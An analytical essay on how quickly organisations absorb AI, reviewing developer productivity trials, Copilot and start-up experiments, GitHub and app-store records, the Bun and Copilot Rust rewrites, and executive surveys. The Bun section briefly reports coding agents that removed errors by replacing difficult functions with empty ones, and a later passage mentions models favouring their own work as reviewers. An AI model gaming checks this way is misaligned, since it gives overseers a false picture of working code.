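How much of this applies depends on the task. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction between "point solutions", which fit into an existing process, and "system solutions", which require a new one. A developer working alone who uses an agent to write a small program is in roughly the same position as the farmer with new seed. At a large company, other people have to review, test and release the code and handle complaints about it, so writing code is more like call switching. Size may therefore have the opposite effect from the one it had at AT&T, with small organisations moving first because they have less to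 reorganise.

Electric motors and telephone exchanges are well-known cases partly because their adoption was slow. David was looking for a precedent for the disappointing computers of the 1980s, and Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because its delay was puzzling. Hybrid corn, which spread quickly, would not have served either purpose. Anyone who reasons only from motors and telephone exchanges will overestimate how long AI adoption will take.

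The famous cases also ended well, which creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose 100 technologies have disappointing results ten years after their launch, and 10 of them later transform the economy while the other 90 fade away. If historians write mostly about the 10, a slow start will look like a sign of later success, even though 90% of slow starts led nowhere. Even broad databases such as Comin and Hobijn's mainly cover technologies that spread widely enough for someone to count them. A fairer test would start with everything that experts considered promising in, say, 1950, and follow all of it, including inventions since forgotten.

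## Experiments with workers and firms

History can't show exactly how much of the productivity gain in the 1920s came from electric motors, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. A randomised trial comes closer to isolating a technology's effect. Researchers decide by chance who gets AI, or who gets help in using it, and then compare the groups. A large difference in results is probably due to the AI or the help, since the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

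Most trials vary the AI without changing the organisation, but a few newer ones give everyone the same AI and vary what people know about using it.

### Developers working on their own projects

Early trials with programmers found large gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which an AI assistant made developers 55.8% more productive at writing a simple web server. It also cites three trials inside firms, by Cui and colleagues, in which AI helped 4,867 developers complete 26% more tasks.

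Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, argued that such results are hard to interpret, because a basic web server resembles much of the code that AI learned from, and a developer who splits one change into three may seem to complete more work without doing any more.

Their own trial, for METR, avoided both problems by using real work and settling the list of tasks in advance. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code, and averaged 1.1 million lines. Each developer listed jobs to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. When they could, most used Cursor, a code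 editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use AI.

The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Over 246 tasks, AI increased the developers' completion time by 19%. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this.) The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that took 100 minutes without AI, they thought they were finishing in 80 minutes when they were taking 119. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

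The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed. Their predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it, where 1 would be perfect.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The researchers had too little data to be confident about any single cause.

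Slow organisations explain little of this result, because the developers chose their own tasks and tools and no legal department held them back. The trial is therefore good evidence that tests overstated what the AI of early 2025 could do for experts. Becker and colleagues also had preliminary evidence of how this could happen. When agents worked alone on some of the same projects, they often wrote core code that was correct and would have passed an automatic test, but they left out documentation or tests, or did not follow the project's preferred style.

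The unwritten knowledge is harder to classify, because a project could write down its conventions for the AI. The trial can't show whether that would have helped. Its sixteen participants also knew their code extremely well, which makes them a hard case for AI. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might substantially speed up work on new or unfamiliar programs.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

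METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

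The ten who returned went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup while working in much the same way on their own projects. This suggests that the older tools had been holding them back, although they had also had more practice by then. But both later confidence intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't rule out AI having no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

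Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15, a 25% saving. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that suit AI out of the trial, the researchers see only the other six. AI cuts the total for those six from 12 hours to 11, an 8% saving. The better AI becomes, the more tasks developers will hold back, so a series of these trials could show a steady 8% while the real gain kept rising.

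In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analyst found some support for this in METR's data. The average speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind they were holding back.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. METR is considering running shorter trials with better pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it.

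The original trial is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them, though surveys are much simpler to run. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the original trial were working more slowly with it. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both results could be right. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group surveyed.

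### Email and meetings in 66 large firms

A developer fixing a bug can do most of the work alone, but many office jobs depend on colleagues. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's email, document and video meeting programs. It could summarise a chain of emails, draft a reply or write up a meeting, but nobody had to use it. For six months, Microsoft's software recorded how the workers spent their time, but not what they wrote.

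Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. Regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks, saved an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings didn't change significantly, even though workers used Copilot most in meetings.

The larger figure needs some care. Keen users may differ from other workers in many ways, so the researchers couldn't simply compare the two. Instead, they divided the average saving by the extra share of workers who became regular users because they had Copilot. Their results imply that this share was about 36%:

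saving for a regular user = 1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

The estimate of 3.6 hours assumes that Copilot saved no time for people who used it only occasionally. If it saved them any, the estimate is too high.

Dillon and colleagues think email changed and meetings didn't because people can change how they handle email on their own, while shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. If this explanation is right, organisations were slow to use a tool that already worked.

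Another possibility, suggested by the companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), is that AI made meetings more useful, so workers moved brainstorming and other work into them. But the kinds of meetings people attended hardly changed. Copilot may also have been unable to shorten meetings, because a good summary helps people who missed the discussion but doesn't settle disagreements between those who were there.

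Workers with more colleagues on Copilot didn't change their meetings any more than others did. This is slight evidence against the coordination explanation, but even in the half of the sample whose colleagues had more access, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. A stronger test would give Copilot to whole departments and randomly assign half of them to agree on new rules for meetings.

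Regular Copilot users finished documents with several authors about three days (25%) sooner, which shows that AI can help with shared work before an organisation changes. But they didn't complete significantly more documents overall. Workers also gained almost four hours a week without email interruptions, but the researchers couldn't see whether their firms produced more as a result. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

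Copilot use varied widely between firms. Workers used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Which firm someone worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, while their earlier working habits explained 12%. All of these firms had volunteered for the trial, so ordinary firms may differ even more. Workers weren't assigned to firms at random, so it is unclear whether training, managers or something else caused the differences.

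### Pairs and individuals at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product development problems either alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. The working paper covers 776 people. The published version covers 791 and reports that individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

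To benefit fully from this, a company might have to change who works with whom. Two people working separately with AI could produce two proposals, each as good as the one they would have produced together without it. If they use AI but still work as a pair, the company gets one proposal, though perhaps a better one. It might then conclude that AI had added little, when working in pairs had limited the gain.

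The trial shows that AI could do valuable work when the researchers had already set up the task and the team, but it can't show whether Procter & Gamble would sell more. Somebody still has to test each proposal, pay for it and find room for it in a factory, so twice as many good proposals could simply leave more of them waiting.

### Training for people who already have AI

If people have a capable tool but don't know what to do with it, training should help even though the AI stays the same. A trial at Scania, a Swedish truck maker, tested this over about six months in late 2024 and early 2025. The trial gave one group of employees access to ChatGPT, a second group access and training, and a third group neither. *GenAI at work*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports the preliminary results.

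Only half of those offered training attended, but the share of heavy users rose from 7% to 12%, and the share who never used the tool fell from 5% to 1%. A director who had access but no training said of the many possible uses, "I don't know where to start."

The groups with AI also produced about three times as many ideas in an exercise as the group without it, and judges who didn't know which group each idea came from rated theirs more highly. This result combines everyone with AI, so it doesn't show what the training added. The exercise topics, urban air quality and composing music, also have little to do with making trucks. About half of the group without access used other AI tools, so the trial probably understates the difference between having AI and having none.

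### Start-ups that learned how others use AI

The ideal experiment for the law firm would keep the AI the same and change the organisation. The nearest real example is *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a trial with 515 start-ups. Kim, Kim and Koning investigated whether firms fail to benefit from AI because they can't work out where in the business to use it, which they call the "mapping problem".

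All of the start-ups joined the same online training programme. According to Buteau's summary of the paper, each got about $25,000 in credits for AI and other tools, and three hours of technical training a week. The two groups differed in what they were taught in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control firms had ordinary lessons on finding customers and testing business ideas, while the other 255 studied how particular companies had reorganised their work around AI.

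One case was FazeShift, which collects payments owed to businesses. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, explains that this normally takes eight steps, with clerks moving information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. A firm could use AI to write the clerks' emails faster and still have to wait for the clerks. FazeShift had AI run the whole sequence, and people handled only the exceptions.

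| Outcome | Start-ups that studied the cases, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 compared with 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of having paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment wanted | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Both groups had the same AI, so the AI's limits can't explain these differences. The control group could evidently have got more out of it, and didn't partly because they lacked knowledge. This is the most direct experimental evidence that firms leave useful capability unused.

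The trial is weaker evidence that organisations can't keep up. Ten weeks of short workshops were enough to change what these firms did, so ignorance might not last long as an obstacle. The typical start-up also had only four people, who could quickly agree on a new way of working. The law firm could study the same cases and still have to persuade its partners, its insurer and its clients. The trial shows that ignorance matters, but it doesn't show how much these other obstacles matter.

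Nielsen adds that founders with technical training didn't gain more than other founders. Under Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity, people who already knew more should have found it easier to learn. But everyone in the trial had technical lessons, which may have removed that advantage.

The revenue result is probably the least secure, although it looks the most impressive. The largest gains were among the top 5% to 10% of firms. If 90 of 100 start-ups earned nothing and the other ten earned $19,000 each instead of $10,000, revenue for the whole group would be 1.9 times as high, even though the other 90 still earned nothing. The top 5% of the treated group is only about 13 firms, so a few lucky contracts could make a large difference. The result for customers is more convincing because each firm counts only once, however successful it is.

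*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the plan the researchers registered at the start of the trial, listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of each start-up's progress, and whether the start-up was still operating six months after the programme. The paper came out in March 2026, before those six months had passed.

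According to the same plan, the workshops encouraged founders to use AI throughout their firms, so some may have reported more uses because they knew what the organisers hoped to hear. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem* points out that the study counted completed tasks but not mistakes. One start-up used AI to plan clinical trials. If the plans contained mistakes and no expert checked them, the firm would still look more productive until a regulator found the mistakes. Some of the new customers may also have come from competitors, which would make the gain to the economy smaller than the gain to the start-ups.

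An earlier trial, reported by Otis, Clarke and colleagues in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser without showing them how other firms had reorganised. It found no detectable effect on average performance. This is weak evidence that AI is useless until a firm learns how to reorganise, because the AI was older, the businesses were very different, and an adviser can only suggest things that the owner then has to do. To separate the effects of AI and the case studies, a trial would need four groups of similar firms: one with AI, one with the case studies, one with both and one with neither.

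### Old tools and willing firms

None of these trials tested the agents of late 2026 inside a firm. The Copilot trial ended in October 2024, and the start-ups finished their programme in late 2025. Findings about what AI can do go out of date quickly, as METR's results for the ten returning developers suggest, but findings about people may last longer. For example, a better model won't by itself make colleagues agree to a shorter meeting, though it might make some meetings unnecessary.

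The trials were also short. The Copilot trial followed workers for six months and the start-up trial followed firms for ten weeks, whereas MacroMed had to move its new machines to another site before its workers gave up their old habits. If reorganising lowers output at first, as the productivity J-curve predicts, a short trial could end before the gains appear and record only the initial drop.

The people and firms who take part aren't typical, which can bias results in either direction. Firms that volunteer for an AI trial are probably keener and better prepared than most, which makes AI look more useful than it would be elsewhere. In METR's follow-up, the keenest users didn't take part, which made AI look less useful.

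Trials of whole firms are also hard to make large enough. *AI Adoption*, a registered trial with small and medium-sized businesses, planned to give every firm a workshop and some of them further support, with about 50 firms in each of two supported groups and 200 in the control group. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect by the usual statistical standard, the effect would have to be roughly

2.8 × √(1/50 + 1/200) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

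Firms' revenues vary so much that one standard deviation is a large sum, so support could be well worth its cost and still appear to have had no effect.

A trial running from August 2026 to June 2027 may show whether knowledge is also the obstacle in a large organisation. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* covers more than 700 relationship managers, who look after clients, in about 300 branches of a bank in Mexico and Spain. All the managers keep their AI tools, and randomly chosen branches get training based on the managers' daily work. If the training has no effect, the bank's rules could still be the obstacle, because a branch can learn new ways of using AI without having the authority to adopt them.

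## What records of software development show

Records of everyday software development cover far more people than the randomised trials did, and they run into 2026. Software is also the fairest domain for testing whether organisations can absorb AI's capabilities, because AI is better at programming than at most other professional work, a developer can install an agent in minutes, and nearly every step leaves a dated record. If AI's output fails to reach users in software, weak models and slow purchasing are less convincing explanations than they would be in law.

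A developer fixing the payment page of an online shop saves a set of related edits, with a short description, as a *commit*. When the fix is ready, she opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to add it to the main version of the program. In a *review*, a colleague or an AI tool reads the change, comments on it, and approves it or asks for something different. Somebody then *merges* the change, or adds it to the main version. A *release* is a numbered version of the program, packaged for people to use.

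These records count activity rather than value. One commit may correct a spelling mistake, and the next may close a serious security hole.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records up to March 2026 with confidential Microsoft data on who was using GitHub Copilot, a family of AI coding tools. They used these data, along with traces that some agents leave in public code, to work out when each developer first used a tool. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, "sync" agents and "async" agents. Sync agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. Async agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

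They used a matched event study, which tracks people before and after an event and compares them with similar people who didn't experience it. They paired each adopter with an about equally active non-adopter, using the non-adopter's record from exactly one year earlier, when secret use of the same tools was much less likely. Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so the non-adopter also had to be active on the matching date. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

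| Increase in | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,600% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

The 741% increase in lines and the 20% increase in releases are for sync agents as a group, though press reports have sometimes credited them to different tools. Claude Code alone raised lines by 981% and releases by 29%, while the estimated effects of GitHub's sync agent and OpenAI's Codex on releases were close to zero. Claude Code's larger effect may reflect more skilled adopters rather than a better tool.

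The totals add up effects from different groups of developers, so nobody in the study went from no AI to all three tools. This also makes the best-known comparison, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that async agents can't release software, so they add only to the commit figure. Without them, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

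The commit figures also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who averaged about 21. Weighting each quarter by its number of commits gives an increase of roughly 70% instead of 109%.

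The release figures exclude most of the sample. Demirer and colleagues measured changes relative to each developer's earlier output, so they had to leave out anyone who hadn't released anything in the 11 weeks before adoption. This would exclude someone who used an agent to publish their first program. The figures also omit most company software, because the study covers only public code.

Busy spells probably explain part of the effect but not most of it. When the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages programs to run on any computer, commits settled about 23% higher after adoption, compared with 109% higher for sync agents.

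### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Weak-link theory predicts this kind of decline, because people still have to do the later steps at their old speed. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human work needed at the next. This means that extra code is a very poor substitute for the work of turning it into a product. Their formula for a single step is

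gain after the step = (0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the gain before the step, so *A* is 2 for a doubling. The 0.75 means that a 1% increase in what arrives from the previous step raises output by about 0.75%, at least for small changes. The elasticity gives the exponent of −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applied once, the formula predicts 54% more files, and the actual increase was 51%. Applied five times, once for each step up to a release, it predicts 9% more releases, and the actual increase was 10%. The researchers chose its two parameters to fit these data, so the match doesn't independently confirm the formula.

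By this formula, if code became infinitely plentiful, *A*^−3 would fall to zero and the number of files would rise by at most 59%. After the remaining four steps, releases would rise by a little over 9%. The autocomplete tool of 2022 had therefore already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing could produce. Sync agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit, which suggests that they help with later steps too. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the commits and pull requests, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of those steps.

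They describe the model as highly stylised and warn against treating it as the real production function. Its biggest weakness may be that much of the loss happens before anyone else sees the code. With sync agents, a 741% increase in lines had shrunk to 109% by the commit stage. Verbose AI code could explain some of that. Review could matter in the later drop, from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, but the study counted pull requests when developers opened them and didn't measure how long reviewers took.

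### More apps without more use

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the extra software reached users. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although that growth began before agents arrived. On Google Play, Android's app store, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

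Total use of new apps did not rise. The researchers measured it by adding up the downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months, or the ratings for iPhone apps. The total was flat for iPhone and Android. For Chrome it kept falling, as it had before agents. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

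Even if people spend no more time on apps, they may be finding ones that suit them better. The researchers think these figures rule out that benefit too, but the figures are compatible with it. If 21% of 50,000 new iPhone apps used to reach ten ratings and 14% of 100,000 do so now, the number reaching ten has risen from 10,500 to 14,000. Some of those extra apps probably suit their users better than anything available before.

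Use may have stayed flat because the extra apps are poor or because good ones are hard to find among so many, and the researchers can't tell which. The figures also leave out improvements to existing apps, as well as software that companies write for themselves.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a company that sells online software to other businesses, which show what happened during review. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Developers could use as much AI as they liked.

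The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The order had little immediate effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. Comparing developers with their coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models and AI reviewers or from something unrelated to AI, so they estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1 in total.

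The developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold in nine months, but only to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request.

AI helped far more with newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of a program's files) that the company had created since 2022. The increase in older repositories was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experts working on large, mature projects.

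The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, because the company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company responded mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers commented also fell, from 39% to 21%.

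The company brought waiting times back down by sending fewer changes through careful human review, and the reviews were no faster. For the slowest tenth of merged pull requests, the minimum time from first commit to merging rose to 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. But for the slowest tenth of those on which a person had commented, it peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

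Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only when somebody notices a mistake and decides to undo it. He and his colleagues had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code would be to change in two years. If the human reviewers had mostly been catching such slow-acting problems, the damage wouldn't show yet.

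This company rebuilt its review process in less than a year, which is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim that organisations can't keep up. But it was unusually keen on AI, and He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper limit than an average. They didn't measure whether customers got a better product.

The two studies disagree about where the growing gains came from. At this company, developers who used AI more gained more, and AI users' advantage over non-users did not clearly grow after any of three major model releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and they credit the model more than practice. If practice matters most, people were slow to learn to use a capable tool, but if the model does, the older tool was the limit.

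Neither study can settle this. Early adopters gained experience while the models were improving, and after the last release in the company's data only 36 of its developers still worked without AI, leaving a very small comparison group.

### Rewriting Bun and the Copilot runtime

Some projects in 2026 went much faster than either study would suggest. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript software. In May its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that Bun kept having. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic,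 which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Fable 5 for the translation.

Sumner first discussed with Claude for three hours how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two more saw only the result and looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. For example, some agents got rid of errors by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing agents to reject long comments excusing a workaround. The agents then kept fixing the program until it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

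Sumner merged the new version on 14 May. Anthropic began to ship it inside Claude Code on 17 June, but on 8 July the public could still get it only as a preview. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun not yet released publicly. Eight weeks after the merge, GitHub's records of the rewrite showed about a million added lines, 6,778 commits and one pull request, but no release.

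Writing the code took 11 days instead of a year, a 33-fold speedup, but at least 55 more days passed without a release. If a version written by hand had also needed those 55 days, the total time would have fallen from 420 days to 66, about a sixfold speedup. The overall speedup would be smaller if this final stage took longer.

GitHub carried out a similar rewrite more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub rewrote the runtime, the program that runs Copilot's agents, in 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub says the job was unaffordable before agents. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović,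 2026) points out that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, a sum that excludes salaries.

The Copilot pull requests must have averaged more than 6,000 lines, about a hundred times the 61-line median at the company that He and colleagues studied. Nobody can read a change that large as closely as one of 61 lines, so the tests probably did much of the checking.

Both projects had an unusually exact specification, because the old program already showed what the new one should do. Bun also had tests written in TypeScript, which worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions, and Willison considers them crucial to the project's success. Few people had to agree on decisions in either project. Sumner chose the language, set the rules and merged the code himself. At GitHub, if the headlines are roughly right, one engineer led most of the work. These conditions remove most of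 the organisational difficulty of an ordinary project, in which someone has to find out what customers want and settle arguments about it.

The speed of Bun's rewrite removed another difficulty. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, so the old program could change very little in that time. Measuring AI's ability task by task would miss this gain.

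Rewrites like these are good evidence that AI can do a year's worth of skilled programming when a machine can check the result. They are weaker evidence about software engineering as a whole, because engineers who fix or extend a program seldom have a finished version to copy. Companies that sell coding agents published both accounts and a third, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), which describes how Microsoft moved that product from Python to Rust while people were using it. Firms seldom publicise rewrites they abandon, so nobody knows how often such projects fail.

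### Why releases grow less than code

The company records are the clearest evidence that human review is the bottleneck. Pull requests piled up, waiting times rose, and the overall delay fell only when more changes bypassed careful review. But a human bottleneck doesn't by itself mean that an organisation is slow to absorb AI, because keeping a person in charge of decisions AI would get wrong is a sensible way to use it. Demirer told Eastwood that people have to do some of the remaining tasks because AI isn't good at them.

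The company's experience could eventually show which of these possibilities is right. If its products are as reliable in 2028 as they were in 2024, much of the old review was unnecessary, and firms that still insist on it are holding back capable AI. If hidden faults accumulate, the reviewers were doing something that AI couldn't. There is some reason to worry, because the company was relying on AI to review AI-written code, and the models in Epoch AI's tests favoured their own work.

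Weak demand could produce the same pattern without any fault in the organisation or the AI. People have only so much time for apps, and a business may not want its accounting software to change every week. Companies also tend to do their most valuable projects first, so cheaper code goes into work that wasn't worth doing before. Sumner says he would never have rewritten Bun without AI. Weak demand fits the flat use of new apps well, but it doesn't explain the review queue, because the company's developers had already decided to make the changes they were waiting to merge.

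Releases are also a crude measure of what developers achieve. A team that releases monthly still publishes twelve versions a year even if each contains twice as many improvements as before, and many online services change daily without numbered versions. The new Bun fixes 128 bugs and uses far less memory in some cases, but Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed" when it reached Claude Code's users. A count of releases or downloads would miss almost all of that improvement. The 20% figure therefore probably understates what sync agents added, though nobody knows by how much.

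It may also be too soon to tell. Demirer and colleagues tracked outcomes for at most 30 weeks after adoption, and the effect of sync agents on releases was still growing gradually. The company that ordered a doubling took ten months to reach it, even by its own narrow measure. Most of the developers in the GitHub study also started with 2025 agents, well before Fable 5. If developers mainly needed more time, releases by that same group should have kept rising through 2026, including among the few who never switched to a newer model.

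## What firms report in surveys and statistics

Most surveys of managers find that firms have taken up AI quickly, with little effect so far on their output or jobs. The surveys cover hotels, builders and law firms, whose work isn't publicly recorded the way software developers' work is. But researchers collected most of the productivity figures before February 2026, and the AI that firms could buy then was weaker than it is now.

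### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). They asked senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks in the United States, Britain and Germany and with a university in Australia.

| Country | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on productivity over the past three years | Expected rise in productivity over the next three years |
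|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

More than 90% also reported no effect on how many people they employed. (The first version of the paper said "over 80%" for both results.) The average gain in productivity so far was 0.29% over three years.

The 69% includes firms that use any AI technology, even robots or self-driving vehicles. Only 41% used language models to write text, which was the most common use. But in Britain, the only country with an earlier survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

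The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, but 28% didn't use it at all and another 41% used it for an hour or less. The remaining 31% accounted for about 86% of the hours.

Light use partly explains small effects. American employees surveyed in December 2025 used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Doubling their output in those hours would raise their total output by 4.5%, and increasing it by a quarter would raise the total by about 1.1%. But employees may use AI so little because their organisations are slow to absorb it, or because it isn't much help with most of their work. Hours of use are also becoming a poor measure of how much work AI does, because an agent can work all day after a two-minute instruction.

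### What the averages leave out

The expected gain of 1.4% is an average of very different forecasts. About 60% of firms expected no effect on productivity, 25% expected a rise of less than 5%, and 12% expected a rise of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, so roughly

average expected rise = 25% × 2.5% + 12% × 7.5% ≈ 1.5%

The published figure is slightly lower because a few firms expected productivity to fall. The 12% of firms that expect the largest gains account for more than half of the total, but the survey doesn't record how large those gains are. An executive who expects AI to double output gives the same answer as one who expects a 6% rise. If those firms expected a 20% rise, the average across all firms would be about 3%. This limitation matters for narrow AGI, which should have large effects in a few domains before it has any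 in most others.

Executives and employees also disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Executives expected it to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. In the United States, executives expected a 1.2% reduction, while employees expected a 0.5% increase. British firms that planned to employ fewer people expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring less, which current employees might not notice.

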